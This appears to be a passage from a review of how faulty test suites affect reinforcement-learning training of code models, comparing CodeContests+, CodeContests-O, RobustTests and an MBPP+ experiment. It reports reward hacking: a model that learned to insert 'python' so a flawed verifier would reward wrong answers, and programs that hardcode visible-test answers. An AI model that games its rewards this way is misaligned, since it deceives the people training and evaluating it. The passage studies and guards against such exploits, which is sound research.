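The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of false positives, because TACO's tests reject more correct programs than HardTests do. Some of the gain could therefore come from rewarding more correct programs rather than fewer wrong ones.

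#### CodeContests+ with a 32-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B once with the original CodeContests tests and once with their CodeContests+ tests, which come from a generator and a validator written by language models. They evaluated both resulting models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, averaging over 15 attempts per problem.

| LiveCodeBench difficulty | Trained with CodeContests | Trained with CodeContests+ |
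|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

Training against the new tests gave better results at every difficulty level, but only the gain on medium problems exceeds about one point. The CodeContests+ run used a filtered subset of problems, on which the new tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones. Wang and colleagues say in one place that both runs used the same problems, but elsewhere they say they compared the filtered subset with the original CodeContests. If both runs used the same problems, the experiment measures the effect of the new tests only where they are accurate; otherwise, some of the gain may come from dropping bad problems.

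Fewer false negatives could explain much of the improvement. The original tests for more than 4,000 problems reject nearly every program, so *J* is close to zero on those problems and a model trained on them would learn very little.

#### CodeContests-O and RobustTests

Cai and colleagues, who built CodeContests-O by revising tests after running them on known correct and wrong programs, report the largest gains. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions, after which it scored 25.1% on LiveCodeBench. They then used GRPO to train copies of the fine-tuned model on different datasets. The second column gives *J* in percentage points, calculated from their measurements on human-written programs.

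| Tests | *J* | LiveCodeBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 57.2 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests | 66.7 | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, one run per command | 71.7 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, five runs per command | 73.2 | 29.6% |
| CodeContests+, three runs per command | 73.9 | 29.2% |
| CodeContests-O | 80.3 | 34.6% |

Tests with a higher *J* tended to produce better models, as the theory predicts, although six results are too few to establish a trend. The model trained with CodeContests-O scored 5.0 points higher than the one trained with the five-run version of CodeContests+, mostly because it did better on easy and medium problems. Every model solved fewer than 3% of the hard problems.

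The HardTests result may be unfair because Cai and colleagues may not have used the HardTests checkers when they measured *J*. If they also left the checkers out of training, the model would have missed rewards for many correct programs.

For RobustTests, which uses deliberately faulty programs to help choose tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen3-32B, limiting every method to about 40 tests per problem. They also tried a partial-credit reward, in which a program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share of tests it passes.

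Partial credit helps when a test is invalid. If one of 40 tests rejects every correct program, an all-or-nothing reward gives the whole group 0 and the model learns nothing. With partial credit, a correct program earns 0.0975 and a program that passes half the tests earns 0.05. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies this small difference.

| Tests | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
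|---|---|---|
| HardTests method | 65.3% | – |
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Inputs written directly by a model | 65.8% | – |
| CodeContests-O | 66.2% | – |
| RobustTests without a validator | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RobustTests | 67.8% | 68.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about three points, but they used partial credit with RobustTests and not with the other tests. With the same all-or-nothing reward, RobustTests leads CodeContests+ by 2.4 points and CodeContests-O by 1.6. Partial credit helped most when the team left out the validator, as one would expect if partial credit makes up for invalid tests.

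In all four studies, the researchers' own tests produced the best model. The ranking of the other test sets varied between studies. CodeContests-O was 5.0 points ahead of CodeContests+ in its creators' experiment but only 0.8 ahead in the RobustTests experiment. Differences in the models and the number of tests could explain some of this, but chance and choices that favour a team's own method probably contribute too.

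#### A preregistered experiment

Zhang's experiment avoids several of these problems. Zhang fixed the main analysis and the threshold for a meaningful difference before any of the training data existed, and repeated each condition five times. One condition rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for passing the original MBPP tests, while the other used only the generated tests in MBPP+. Both conditions used the same 250 tasks and ran for 400 steps.

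During training, the model with the weaker tests earned rewards 8.37 percentage points more often. But on tasks neither model had trained on, the model with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Two other small models also showed no loss above the preregistered limit of 1.5 points.

The wrong programs seem to have come from mistakes the models already made, since untrained versions produced the same kinds of wrong output. The most common error appeared in 55 different programs that were verified to be wrong. Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests, even when training lasted twice as long.

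Either kind of training improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by less than three points, which left limited room for a benefit to show. The MBPP+ tests also reject some acceptable programs, which could have offset part of their advantage.

Weak tests may also do more harm on contest problems. These problems are harder, so a larger share of the rewards can go to wrong code. A wrong MBPP program usually passes because of a gap in one task's tests, so learning it helps little on other tasks. In contests, however, a model could learn to try every possibility instead of looking for a fast method, which would pass on every problem whose tests are too small. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits He and colleagues' finding that 30% of the models' incorrect programs were too slow.

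### Do false positives or false negatives do more harm?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. The most harmful errors are false positives that a model can learn to trigger. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier for arithmetic tasks also rewarded wrong answers containing "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. Gupta and Joshi classify the weak MBPP tests as a much milder case, because the model didn't learn to exploit them.

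False negatives mainly remove chances to learn, which slows training and can also lower the final result. In Xu and colleagues' study of mathematics training, the final score was 51.8% with the natural false negatives of a rule-based checker and 54.5% when a second model corrected them.

When false positives and false negatives are both random and *J* is the same, false positives seem to reduce accuracy more. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code experiments by Rad and colleagues, with *J* at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

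The equation suggests that avoiding false positives matters more on problems the model rarely solves, and avoiding false negatives matters more on those it usually solves. If 1% of programs are correct and *J* is 0.3, learning is about eight times slower when all the errors are false positives than when they are all false negatives. False positives make the rewards vary more, which increases σ, while a verifier with only false negatives rarely rewards anything on such a problem. If 99% of programs are correct, the effect reverses, and learning is about eight times slower when all the errors are false negatives.

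#### Where the studies disagree

Some studies conclude that training tolerates a lot of noise in the rewards, while others call noise destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of this disagreement to different kinds of noise. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and their model still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Zhu and Kang instead used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Their results worsened steadily as the share of wrong answers in the key grew, with a loss of about nine points when all of them were wrong. A test whose wrong expected output matches a common bug resembles the second case, so experiments with randomly reversed rewards probably make such tests look safer than they are.

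Some models also tolerate incorrect rewards better than others. A Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although *J* was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

Researchers still disagree about what to optimize. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* recommends prioritizing precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing *J*. This choice can affect which tests to use. For example, a new test that rejects another 2% of wrong programs and another 3% of correct ones lowers *J* but raises precision on a problem that the model rarely solves.

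The evidence may not apply to every coding model. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents, such as those that fix bugs in repositories.

### Looking for weak tests before training

Developers can look for such errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes verifiers by generating answers that are wrong in known ways and checking which ones the verifiers accept. For code, these answers included programs that store the answers to the visible tests, print the expected text instead of returning it, or fail on special cases.

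Ray started with a deliberately weak verifier and added one check at a time. These are the results on 100 wrong programs:

| Checks | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Visible tests only, with printed text accepted as an answer | 55 |
| Function must return the right value | 26 |
| Hidden tests added | 0 |
| Function name and time limit checked as well | 0 |

The zero shows that the first two additions closed the gaps these cases were designed to find. It doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. It might show that the rate is below 3% if the 100 programs were a random sample of a model's mistakes, but they aren't. Ray similarly describes the strict verifier as a stand-in for correctness that is error-free only on the generated cases.

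The set also contained no correct programs, so it can't expose a verifier that rejects everything. In the same study, a standard tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Ray also ran the strict code verifier on 4 correct and 16 wrong programs, and it judged all 20 correctly. Four correct programs are too few to estimate the false negative rate well, since a verifier that rejected half of all correct programs would still accept all four about 6% of the time.

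Zhang used the model's own programs instead. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This predicted fairly well which tasks would receive questionable rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training tasks that this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

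A developer could therefore repair a few tasks first. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the questionable rewards. The check requires a stronger suite for comparison, so it can't find mistakes that both suites miss. Sixteen programs are also too few for tasks that the model rarely solves. On three tasks where one to four of the 16 programs had passed the original tests, the check found no problem, but more than half of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger suite.
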